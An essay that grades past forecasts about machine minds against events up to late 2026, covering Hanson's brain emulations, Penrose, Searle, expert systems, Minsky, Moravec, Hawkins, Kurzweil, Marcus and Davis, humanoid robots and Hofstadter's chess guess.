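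Researchers published the roundworm's wiring in 1986. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was trying to model the worm at MIT, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if modelling it was still an open problem in 2020. Asterisk's *We can must and will simulate nematode brains* (2025) reports that it is still open. Models can reproduce particular behaviours, but nobody has a faithful copy of the worm, even though all 300 of its neurons have been mapped.

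Computer hardware is the smallest obstacle to simulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simulation would take about 10¹⁹ operations a second and one to three million gigabytes of memory. That speed is 100,000 times Moravec's 1998 estimate, which didn't account for simulating real neurons. Large data centres are already that fast, although moving data between chips quickly enough remains a problem.

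### The fly in 2026

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of a fruit fly's brain in a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the simulated fly walking, turning and grooming its antennae. The model has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections, copied from a real fly's wiring. Each simulated neuron is very simple. It adds incoming signals to a total that leaks away over time, and fires if the total gets high enough.

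The simulated fly's connections never change, so it can't form a memory. Hanson's economy couldn't work with ems like that, because employers have to train ems before copying them. The fly's behaviour is evidence that wiring carries a lot of information, but a model can walk convincingly without being a faithful copy of the brain that inspired it. Zanichelli and colleagues want stricter tests for future models, such as whether they respond as the animal does when particular neurons are switched on or off. Philip Shiu, one of the report's authors, owns shares in Eon.

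Brain maps have continued to improve. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain presented a map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, made by Google, the Janelia Research Campus and others, in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. According to Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome*, the map joins the brain and nerve cord of a single animal, which matters because the nerve cord helps control the legs and wings. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* still puts emulation of a human brain a few decades away.

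### Why Hanson expected brains first

Hanson's date for cheap ems could therefore still prove right. His claim that ems would come first looks much weaker. In *Researcher returns diminish*, a defence of the book, he wrote that even if ems took many centuries, they would come before human-level AI built by "the usual methods", meaning algorithms that people code by hand, including statistical ones.

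Hanson's main evidence came from asking AI researchers how much of the way to human ability their own specialities had come in the previous twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent. At that rate, going the whole way would take 200 to 400 years. *AGI Timelines* (2016), a blog post published a week after the book, identified slow progress in other AI as one of the book's most important assumptions. It also reported Scott Alexander's complaint that Hanson had preferred informal surveys like this one to more rigorous surveys with earlier dates.

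If the rate had continued, between 2016 and 2026 the typical speciality would have covered another 2.5 to 5 per cent of the distance to human-level ability. Translation, speech recognition, programming and mathematics have all advanced much further than that. Progress in robotics fits Hanson's forecast better, but it seems very unlikely that the typical speciality still needs centuries.

Even after language models became news, Hanson's *When will computers be smarter than humans?* gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI and called emulation "a bit more likely" than language models to get there first. He was pretty sure that human-level AI wouldn't arrive within thirty years and offered to bet on it. He reasoned that people earned far more than machines, and that AI's share of all earnings was tiny and rising very slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue in July 2026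 was less than a thousandth of world output, so the share is still tiny, but it is no longer rising slowly.

Hanson's best reply is that he wrote a conditional forecast. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says the book analyses what the world would look like if ems were the first cheap human-level AI. A grader can't mark his economics of ems false if ems don't come first. Hanson (2026) was still presenting the subject ten years after the book came out, in a recorded talk called *The Age of EM*. But the condition that ems come first, which was his reason for thinking the scenario deserved a book, looks very unlikely to be met.

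Hanson went wrong partly by comparing emulation with programs that people would have to write. Engineers can train a neural network without understanding how intelligence works, just as they could copy a brain without understanding it, but training doesn't require a brain scanner. Faster computers were one of Hanson's three requirements for brain emulations, but so far they have helped neural networks much more. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, now examines whether emulation could be developed soon enough to make the arrival of other AI safer.

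### Penrose and the limits of calculation

Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that human understanding depends on something no computer can calculate. A faithful emulation of a human on ordinary chips would have proved him wrong. He started from Gödel's theorem, as Lucas had, and the later book includes a version of the argument about calculations that never finish.

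Some calculations obviously run for ever, such as a search for an odd number that is the sum of two even ones. Suppose mathematicians recognise such calculations by following a procedure, A. Number all the calculations that take one whole number as input, and let A(q, n) finish only when it has established that calculation q never finishes on input n.

1. Give A the same number twice. A(n, n) now depends on only one number, so it must appear somewhere in the numbered list, say as calculation k.
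2. Let n be k. Then A(k, k) and calculation k on input k are the same calculation.
3. If A(k, k) finished, it would have established that this very calculation never finishes, which is a contradiction. So if A makes no mistakes, it runs for ever.
4. We therefore know that calculation k never finishes on input k, but A can't establish it.

Anyone who knows that procedure A is sound, meaning that it never gives a wrong answer, can establish a truth that A cannot. Penrose concluded that mathematicians don't rely on any procedure they could know to be sound. The reasoning up to this point is widely accepted. But mathematicians might still be following a procedure that sometimes makes mistakes, or a sound one too complicated for them to verify. Penrose considered both possibilities in *Shadows of the Mind* and found them implausible. Most of his critics disagree with him on this point.

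If no procedure explains mathematical insight, the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics isn't enough, because a computer can simulate it, though perhaps very slowly. Penrose therefore proposed new physics. A quantum object can be in a combination of two states, and he suggested that gravity forces it into one of them after about ħ/E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E measures how much the two arrangements of mass differ gravitationally. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells.

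Combinations of quantum states are fragile. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that in microtubules they would break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, while nerve signals take around a thousandth of a second. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated times of up to a ten-thousandth of a second. The question is still open, but even long-lived quantum states in neurons would not show that they do anything a computer can't.

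Penrose made a claim that readers could check. He held that computers couldn't properly simulate even the outward effects of conscious thought, so a machine's lack of understanding should eventually show in its behaviour. His examples included a chess position that a beginner could hold by keeping a wall of pawns closed. Deep Thought, one of the best programs of the time, captured a rook, opened the wall and lost. Original mathematics is the natural place to look for the same weakness, because Penrose thought human insight was clearest there.

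### What the proofs of 2026 test

In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science (September 2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. How much of the insight came from the AI is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

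The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are a cleaner test. Anthropic and then OpenAI released them in November, as Aaronson (November 2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a grid of any size, the two differ only in the determinant's minus signs, but these make the determinant easy to calculate even for large grids. Mathematicians had suspected since the late 1970s that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. Both proofs confirm this, and both were written by AI and have versions for the proof checker Lean.

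These results are very hard to reconcile with the idea that machines are weak at mathematical insight in practice. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect that anyone will ever again need him to prove a theorem. In *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz saying that most of his colleagues feel grief.

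Penrose's best reply is that a proof in Lean follows from Lean's rules, and he never denied that a machine could reach such a proof, if only by trying every possible sequence of steps. But the AI can't have found its proofs that way, because there are far too many sequences to try. He could add that the networks learned from human mathematics and borrowed the insight in it. This argument is harder to dismiss, but human mathematicians learn in the same way, and none of them had managed to solve these problems using published work.

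The proofs are stronger evidence against an earlier step in Penrose's argument, where he found it implausible that mathematicians use an unsound procedure. A language model is a procedure that makes mistakes, and nobody can verify that it is sound, so Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent it from doing what mathematicians do. Developers let it guess and use a checker to catch the errors, and it now does deep mathematics. Human brains might still work differently, and a theorem about permanents can't settle that or show whether the system that proved it is conscious.

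### Searle's room

The philosopher John Searle thought a machine's behavior might not reveal its lack of understanding. In a 1980 paper, and for general readers in *Minds, Brains and Science* (1984), he imagined himself locked in a room, following written rules for answering questions in Chinese. The rules are so good that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. He argued that a computer running the same program would understand no more than he did, since it too would only be manipulating symbols by their shapes.

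Searle thought that machines could have minds, because he regarded the brain as a machine. But he held that brains produce understanding through their "causal powers", as stomachs digest food, and that running a program isn't enough to reproduce those powers, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anybody wet. He thought a different material might also produce understanding if it had the right powers, though he couldn't say what they were.

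The usual objection is that the whole room understands Chinese, even if the man inside doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, leave the room and still not understand Chinese. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the argument relies on trusting our intuitions about the room and assuming that they also apply to computer programs, and philosophers disagree about both.

Armstrong and colleagues extract three predictions from Searle's paper. One is that symbolic AI would fail because its builders mistook labels for understanding. A program might have a symbol called "red" without knowing anything about red things outside its own small world. They mark this prediction as true, which is reasonable, although symbolic AI could have failed for other reasons. Another is that philosophical progress on how symbols get their meaning might help people design better AI. They mark this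 as true too, citing the move away from symbolic AI, but that shows only that the old approach had failed. Philosophers had little to do with the success of the neural networks that replaced it.

The last prediction is that, all else being equal, a team using brain-like components should be more likely to build a machine that passes for human in conversation than a team programming a computer. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues thought it was too early to judge. Since then, computers have made far more progress than laboratory-grown neurons, which have learned to play a crude version of the video game Pong. The prediction looks wrong about which approach would work first, but companies spent vastly more on chips, and nobody has compared the two approaches on equal terms.

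Searle can accept every proof of 2026 without changing his mind. The program he imagined already answered perfectly, so neither better answers from real programs nor a language model's mistakes affect his argument. Readers who want to know what machines will be able to do can set it aside, but anyone deciding whether a machine can suffer still has to answer it.

### Telling a favourite from a requirement

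Authors who make this mistake usually have a good case that a particular technology is possible, but then write as if machine minds had to wait for it. A reader can check for the mistake by asking what the technology is supposed to supply and whether anything else could supply it. Kurzweil expected nanotubes to supply fast, cheap computing, but any other fast, cheap hardware would do. Hanson expected scanners to supply a working design that nobody had to understand. Training was another possible way to get one, since neural networks in 2016 were already learning from examples to recognise images and play Go.

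Some authors say instead that computers lack some ingredient a mind needs. This is a forecast about what computers will do only if the author says what a machine without that ingredient would fail to do. Penrose was specific enough about this for events to count against him. Searle thought that lacking the ingredient would not limit what a machine could do, so he made no such forecast.

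## Errors about how minds would be built

Many authors before Hanson also assumed that people would have to write a mind's program themselves if they couldn't copy a brain. They were more hopeful than he was because they thought they knew what to write. Their books describe their designs in enough detail to compare them with the systems that eventually worked.

### Knowledge written by hand

In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck expected machine intelligence to depend mainly on stored knowledge. Feigenbaum had helped pioneer expert systems for chemistry and medicine, and he thought their success came more from the subject knowledge they contained than from clever reasoning. Engineers would interview specialists and program their answers into a computer as rules. Feigenbaum and McCorduck called this work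 knowledge engineering and predicted that it would dominate computing by the 1990s. They also warned Americans that Japan was about to take the lead.

In 1982, Japan's government launched a ten-year project to design computers around logic. They would run programs in the style of Prolog, a language in which people state facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. For example, a programmer might enter the facts that Anna is Ben's parent and Ben is Clara's, plus the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Asked for Clara's grandparents, the machine looks for Clara's parent and finds Ben, then looks for Ben's parent and finds Anna. The planners wanted many processors working at once to make 100 million to a billion such inferences a second.

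The magazine Compute! (1983) explained the emphasis on symbols by saying that much of people's work "involves reasoning, not calculating". That distinction turned out to be a poor guide to how AI would be built, because today's AI reasons by calculating. A language model does little except multiply and add enormous tables of numbers.

Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces The New York Times's report on the end of the project in June 1992. The project had cost $400 million, missed many of its goals and failed to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The engineers had built working parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, but ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few customers had a reason to buy one designed for logic. The project did train hundreds of engineers,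 perhaps thousands, in advanced computer science.

The main problem was getting the rules, and faster inference wouldn't have solved it. A rule that birds fly needs exceptions for penguins, birds with broken wings and birds in small boxes, and people know far more exceptions than they can list. McCarthy visited the project in its early days, asked who was working on common sense, and learned that nobody was.

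The most determined attempt to write down common sense was Cyc, a system Douglas Lenat started in 1984 at a Texas research consortium that American companies had set up in response to the Japanese. In 1986 he estimated that Cyc would need 250,000 rules. He hoped it would then know enough to learn the rest by reading, but by 2017 it had about 24.5 million rules and still couldn't.

The prediction that knowledge engineering would dominate computing in the 1990s was false. The jacket of *The Fifth Generation* also promised that the Japanese machines would understand written and spoken language. If the deadline was 1992 and language models did this in about 2023, it took forty years instead of nine, a lateness factor of about 4.4. Language models also use a method the book hadn't proposed. Feigenbaum and McCorduck did better with an "intelligent newspaper" that would learn what amused or angered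 its readers by watching them browse. Social media feeds now do this using statistics from billions of clicks, so the book was more accurate about the product than about how it would work.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, expected the Japanese to build some remarkable hardware, but "nothing radically in advance of American designs". He thought the project had very little chance of anything like full success. Both forecasts came true. In the same review, he called it absurd to think that machines would ever handle the whole range of problems that people do. He gave no deadline, so nobody can settle that claim, but it looks much weaker in 2026 than his judgement of the Japanese project.

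A rival approach was getting far less attention. Wright (2026) recalls interviewing Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network researcher, in 1983. Hinton talked energetically about "massive parallelism", in which many simple nodes work at the same time and the system's abilities lie in the connections between them. After publishing his article, Wright came across Hinton's name only occasionally for four decades. The Japanese planners were right that AI would need many processors working in parallel, but they planned to run the wrong programs on them.

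### A society of simple agents

Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) consists of 270 essays, most of them a page long. He describes a mind as a large organisation of "agents", each too simple to have a mind. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder starts the work and hands part of it to Add, which calls on Find, Get and Put. None of them knows what a tower is. Other agents compete for control, including one that tries to knock the tower down. To remember how it solved a problem, the mind connects a "K-line" to the agents that were active at the time. Activating the line later returns the mind to roughly the same state.

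In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky argued that intelligence comes from the variety of the mind's parts and that no single principle explains it. This is the book's most testable claim, and most of the evidence is now against it. The layers of a typical language model have nearly the same design, and a single training procedure sets all the weights. Parts of the network do specialise as it learns, and some models send each word fragment to a few "expert" sub-networks, but engineers don't decide what each expert will be good at. Minsky could answer that training produces the society of agents he described, but engineers evidently didn't need his theory of the agents to build such a system.

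Minsky wanted to explain how mindless parts could add up to a single mind. The teams of AI agents that companies now run, such as the 10,000 or so agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, look like a closer match to his theory, but each agent is already a complete language model that could explain what a tower is. The success of a large team therefore isn't evidence for or against his explanation.

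Nobody can grade the book as a whole, because Minsky gave no date and never specified a program that would implement the theory.

### From movement upwards

In the 1970s Moravec worked at Stanford on a robot cart with bicycle wheels and a camera. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview with him, the cart would stand still for 10 to 15 minutes while its computer processed the camera's images, then roll forward a metre and stop again. Moravec concluded that the unconscious work of seeing and moving makes up most of intelligence.

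He therefore wanted to build machines in roughly the order that animals had evolved. The first robots would find their way around, the next would learn from success and failure, the third would rehearse their actions in a simulated world before trying them, and the last would reason. Platt (1995), in *Superhumanism*, gives the timetable as universal robots capable of complex operations by 2010, a forecast that failed, followed by fully conscious machines by 2030 and human-level intelligence by 2040.

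In *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that robotics and symbolic AI, starting from opposite ends, would eventually meet and produce fully intelligent machines. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* asks whether neural networks connected the two traditions or bypassed both. For language models, "bypassed" is the better answer, since they learned to converse and reason without a body or hand-written logic. Roboticists have since started building on language models. In 2023, Google took a network trained on text and pictures from the web and trained it further to control a robot arm.

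Moravec agreed to be interviewed in April 2026. In Huxiu's account, he says that AI is broadly on the course he predicted and won't take much longer. But he got the design wrong. He had expected an advanced AI to consist of purpose-built modules, in which programmers would encode particular abilities and allow or forbid particular actions, whereas neural networks develop their own structure from data.

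Hinton and Moravec worked on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, but Moravec didn't take Hinton's neural networks seriously. He compared them to a cargo cult, whose members build control towers and aeroplanes out of bamboo and expect them to work like real ones. Moravec was astonished when ChatGPT appeared. His objection was reasonable, because nobody knew enough about the brain to copy it properly, but the networks turned out not to need an accurate copy.

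The mistake also affected his forecasts, because he had assumed that people would write every detail of a robot's motives into its modules. He now doubts that anyone can control neural networks in that way.

Moravec's opinion that he is on schedule deserves some of the same caution as Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions. Computing power did arrive on time, but Moravec says his latest robot vacuum cleaner is the first to do what he expected of one in the 1980s. His admission about the modules is more convincing because it counts against him.

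### Theories of the cortex

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot pocket computer, looked for a design in the brain. *On Intelligence* (2004), which he wrote with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee, builds on a 1978 suggestion by the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, looks much the same all over, so Mountcastle proposed that it does the same thing everywhere, whether the input comes from the eyes, the ears or the skin.

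Hawkins thought that this common task was prediction. In his theory, the cortex stores sequences of patterns, recalls what usually comes next and passes anything unexpected up to higher levels. You have probably never thought about the position of your front doorknob, but if somebody moved it a few centimetres, you would notice as soon as you reached for it, because your brain predicts where your hand will meet it.

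In 2005 Hawkins co-founded a company, Numenta, to turn the theory into software. Its programs learned to spot unusual readings in data streams, such as those from computer servers, but never rivalled mainstream neural networks at language or vision. Even so, Hawkins came closer than the other authors to the principle that worked, because language models also learn by predicting what comes next. He overestimated how much of the cortex engineers would have to imitate. He criticised ordinary neural networks for neglecting time, feedback and the brain's structure, but their successors work despite having little in common with a real cortex.

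Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* (2012) describes the cortex as about 300 million pattern recognisers arranged in a hierarchy. A low-level recogniser might respond to the crossbar of a capital A, a higher one to the whole letter, and one higher still to the word "APPLE". Signals also travel downwards. Once the word recogniser has received A, P, P and L, it makes the recogniser for E easier to trigger.

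Kurzweil recommended building machine minds with hierarchical hidden Markov models, a method he knew from speech recognition. Such a program treats a recording as the product of a hidden sequence, such as the sounds a speaker intended, and calculates the most likely sequence. People choose the model's general layout, and the program learns the probabilities from examples. Kurzweil wanted to improve the layout with genetic algorithms, which copy the most successful designs with random changes.

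The timing was unlucky, because in the autumn of 2012 a neural network by Hinton and two of his students won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Speech researchers were already replacing parts of their older systems with neural networks.

Kurzweil came closer in 1999, when he predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms would take up most computing by 2019. The claim about neural networks was premature, but it is probably true in 2026 if we count operations, because AI chips perform so many of them. Genetic algorithms are still a minor technique. A grader who scores the two claims separately would count one late success and one failure, but under Luu's stricter rule the whole prediction is false.

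### What worked

Engineers specify much less about a language model than these authors expected.

| Design | Where the knowledge comes from | What determines the internal structure |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth-generation computers | Interviews with experts | Engineers |
| Minsky's society | Experience, stored in links between agents | The theory of agents, plus growth |
| Moravec's robots | Programmers, then practice in the world | Programmers, one module at a time |
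| Hawkins's and Kurzweil's software | Streams of data | A theory of the cortex |
| Language models | Text, then practice on tasks | Training, within a general-purpose design |

Training begins with a huge collection of text, cut into word fragments. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the fragment that actually came next. If it gave "Budapest" a 20 per cent chance after "the capital of Hungary is", the error would be 1.6, and at 90 per cent it would be 0.1. *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking* compares reducing this error to hiking down into a valley by making sure every step goes downhill.

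Small improvements in prediction can require a lot of knowledge. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective novel that ends with the detective naming the murderer. A program that had learned only grammar could predict that a name comes next, but to predict the right name it would have to follow the plot.

A network with only this training continues text in whatever style it finds, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the choices that led to high scores become more likely. Sometimes people's preferences between answers determine the score. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, so developers can train the model on far more problems than people could mark. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton calls the resulting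 systems much more similar to people than to computer programs.

Text prediction was an old idea, but almost no book presented it as the way to build a mind. Shannon had published experiments on guessing the next letter in 1951, and engineers later used prediction to compress files and to help speech recognisers choose between similar-sounding words. Crude models that looked back only a few words were good enough for those jobs, but they wrote gibberish, so prediction seemed an unlikely basis for intelligence. Many authors also assumed that a mind uses language to report what it already understands, which suggested building the understanding first. Even Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published only a few years before the first large language models, described an agent maximising a goal. Experiments couldn't settle whether prediction could produce intelligence until the web supplied enough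 text and graphics processors supplied enough compute. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter did take the idea seriously, and in 2006 he set up a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia. He reasoned that compressing text well requires predicting it well, which in turn requires something like understanding.

### Testing *Rebooting AI*

By 2019 neural networks were clearly useful, and the dispute had shifted to whether they were enough. In *Rebooting AI*, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, wouldn't produce reliable understanding by itself. They wanted engineers to give machines frameworks for time, space and causality, and ways to reason with those frameworks.

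One of Marcus and Davis's tests uses a children's story in which a boy asks a man whether he has lost his pocketbook, and the man slaps his pocket and shouts that he has. A reader can tell that the man was checking for the pocketbook and hadn't noticed the loss until the boy spoke. Marcus and Davis doubted that the machines of the day could work this out. In 2020 they tried similar tests on GPT-3, including a story in which a thirsty person with a cold pours a glass of cranberry juice, absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice and drinks it. GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" as the continuation of the story.

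Models now routinely answer questions like these, even about stories written after their training ended. They learned this from data, without the frameworks that Marcus and Davis recommended. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are even harder to reconcile with the view that neural networks only match superficial patterns.

Marcus argued in 2025 that the field had adopted the kind of hybrid he had long recommended, because today's best systems use symbolic tools. They write and run code, search for information and submit proofs to checkers such as Lean. These tools do help. For example, a model that runs a program to multiply two long numbers is more dependable than one that does it unaided.

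But the network still has to produce the proof before Lean can check it. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad while working in ordinary language, with no proof checker, which is good evidence that not all of the networks' reasoning comes from their tools. Learning when to use a calculator is also quite different from having a theory of space and time built in.

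| Reading of *Rebooting AI* | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Networks trained only on data won't answer common-sense questions about unfamiliar stories | False |
| Machines need built-in frameworks for time, space and causality before they can understand | False, if behaviour is the test of understanding |
| Neural networks alone won't be reliable enough for important unsupervised work | Open |
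| The strongest systems will combine neural networks with symbolic tools | True |

Marcus and Davis did best on reliability. The one-in-five failure rate that METR measured on three-hour tasks would be unacceptable in many jobs, though it is far lower than that of any system in 2019. Whether more training can close the gap is still unknown, so that point should not yet be counted for or against them.

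### When the date depends on the author's own project

By the time Feigenbaum wrote that knowledge engineering would take over, he had co-founded two companies that sold AI systems. Kurzweil recommended a method from his own speech-recognition work, and Hawkins started a company to develop his theory. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, the journalist John Horgan reports that Minsky told him Freud had the best theories so far, next to his own, of what it takes to make a mind. Sceptics have projects too, and Marcus co-founded a company to give robots common sense in the year *Rebooting AI* came out.

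An author's personal stake in an approach does not show that the author is wrong. Hinton backed his own research for decades, and it worked. The stake leads to a forecasting error when the author presents the time the project needs as the time until machine minds arrive. In *The Fifth Generation*, much of the timetable came from the length of a government programme. A reader can restate such a forecast as "if this approach works, it will take ten years" and then look for the author's reasons for thinking it will work, since without them the forecast is only a plan.

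The roboticist Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. An author writing during that time can easily mistake a slow rival approach for a failed one, as Moravec did with the work down the corridor.

Despite that mistake, Moravec's forecast held up better than Feigenbaum's because it depended less on his own design. The cheap computing he predicted was as useful for Hinton's networks as it would have been for Moravec's modules. Feigenbaum's forecast depended on experts putting most of what they knew into rules, and faster computers couldn't do that for them.

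## Errors about which abilities would come first, and which never

Expert systems could suggest treatments for blood infections decades before any robot could reliably clear a cluttered table. Most early forecasters would have guessed the opposite order because they ranked tasks by how hard people find them, and people need years of study to practice medicine but can pick up a cup as small children.

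Ranking tasks this way was reasonable in 1955. The Dartmouth proposal of that year aimed to make machines use language and form concepts, and said ten men could make a significant advance on at least one such problem in two months. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, computers were already doing mathematics that only very impressive people could do, so nobody had much reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be far harder. Nathaniel Rochester, one of the proposers, had designed the IBM 701, whose memory held 73,728 bits, or about nine kilobytes. Anyone who expected intelligence from such machines was also assuming that most of the brain's activity was unnecessary for it.

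Sceptics often relied on the same ranking. They chose a skill that seemed especially deep in people and predicted that machines would never acquire it, or would acquire it only along with every other human skill.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or do intelligence tests as well as adults, but "difficult or impossible" to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. He explained this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very good at it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people do it badly and assume the task itself is hard.

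In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) took his evidence from laboratories. By 1965, he recalled, programs were proving theorems and solving calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. A few years later, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to their computers, but the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had two chess computers good enough to rank among the world's top hundred players, but somebody had to type in the moves, and the university's robots could barely move the pieces.

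He estimated that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense. The estimate for arithmetic is plausible. William Shanks spent years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand and got every digit after the 527th wrong, while a computer produced a billion digits in 1989.

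In 2026, AI proves theorems and writes software while robots struggle with housework. This seems to confirm Moravec's paradox, but the order in which other abilities arrived fits it much less well.

| Ability | Moravec's ranking for machines | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Easier | A computer beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Harder | Rapid progress from 2012 |
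| Common sense about everyday situations | Harder | Language models became fairly good at it by about 2023 |
| Proving theorems | Easier | Simple proofs by 1965, but major open problems only in 2026 |
| Handling unfamiliar objects | Harder | Still poor |

If reasoning were simply easier than perception, machines would have done original mathematics long before they could tell a cat from a dog. The programs that Moravec admired in 1988 could reason only in small, tidy worlds. Narayanan (2026) notes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that one of them, STRIPS, solved problems such as stacking blocks, and that programs of this type broke down on messier ones.

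Narayanan also argues that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and compare their difficulty for people and for machines. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of a picture, and mostly avoid those that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. That leaves mostly tasks that are hard for one and easy for the other, which makes human and machine difficulty look like opposites. According to the encyclopedia entry *Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Allen Newell made a related complaint in 1983, when he called it a "myth" that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate and that abilities people share with animals were very difficult.

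Narayanan's criticism is convincing against the paradox as a general law, but less so against Moravec's narrower observation that robotics was much harder than most people expected. Narayanan suggests that success at reasoning depends more on whether somebody can check the answers quickly, which fits the mathematics of 2026 well. The supply of examples probably matters too. The web contains billions of photographs and sentences, but no comparable record of what fingers feel when they untangle a cable. These explanations are easier to give now than they would have been in 1988, though, and they would need to predict some future successes before they deserved much more trust than the paradox.

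### Robots at home and at work

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) predicts that the hands of robots in everyday use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He has been building humanoid robots since 1992, and his former company Rethink Robotics delivered thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories. He also has a stake in the argument, because he and Marcus co-founded a company that builds wheeled robots.

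Brooks thinks developers are training robots on the wrong data. Their videos usually show a slow pinching grip, whereas people can feel for an object they can't see or sort several small things in one hand. When companies demonstrate robots in person, somebody usually operates them remotely. Batteries last minutes, and a robot that falls over needs a person to pick it up.

Walking robots are also dangerous to stand near. Factory robots have a red button that cuts the power, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting it might make the robot fall on somebody. Brooks estimates that the danger increases roughly with the cube of a robot's weight, so doubling the weight would make it about eight times as dangerous. Many manufacturers now make light robots. These can't carry much or support an old person getting out of bed, even though care of the elderly is one of the main reasons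 companies give for building humanoids.

The best evidence against Brooks is the work of a humanoid made by the company Figure, which spent eleven months in a BMW factory in South Carolina, ending in November 2025. By Figure's own count, which BMW has not disputed, the robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in just over 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds (Interesting Engineering, *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check*, 2026). Brooks was therefore too harsh when he wrote two months later that humanoids had not demonstrated any practical work. But moving the same kinds of part all day in a fixed place is close to what ordinary factory robots have done for decades, so it is little evidence of how humanoids would do in kitchens.

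Few factories have gone even that far. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* finds real industrial use at a few named sites and notes that some widely repeated totals did not come from the manufacturers. In January 2026 Elon Musk said Tesla was not using its Optimus robots in its factories "in a material way" and that they were there mainly to learn.

Household robots are further behind. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) reported in August that start-ups were beginning to test humanoids for household use, and that experts expected wide adoption to take years. Frandino's *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (2026) described in October a San Francisco company that was counting on humanoids for a cleaning service. Newman's *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026) observes that the public still has no robot equivalent of ChatGPT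 to try, so people judge progress from videos. These can mislead, because a company can film a hundred attempts and publish only the one that worked.

Moravec was himself too optimistic about robots. In 1991 he predicted that by 2010 universal robots would do jobs such as cleaning bathrooms and cooking gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. Such robots have already taken at least 1.8 times as long as he expected. He knew that perception and movement were the hard part, but he still thought a thousandfold increase in computing power would be enough for a robot cook.

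### Chess without conversation

Near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game by saying, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

Hofstadter had some evidence for this. In the 1970s the best chess programs played like good amateurs. Experiments showed that strong human players quickly recognise a type of position and the plans that suit it, instead of working through huge numbers of moves. His friend Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess expert, argued that programs would need the same ability to play at the highest level.

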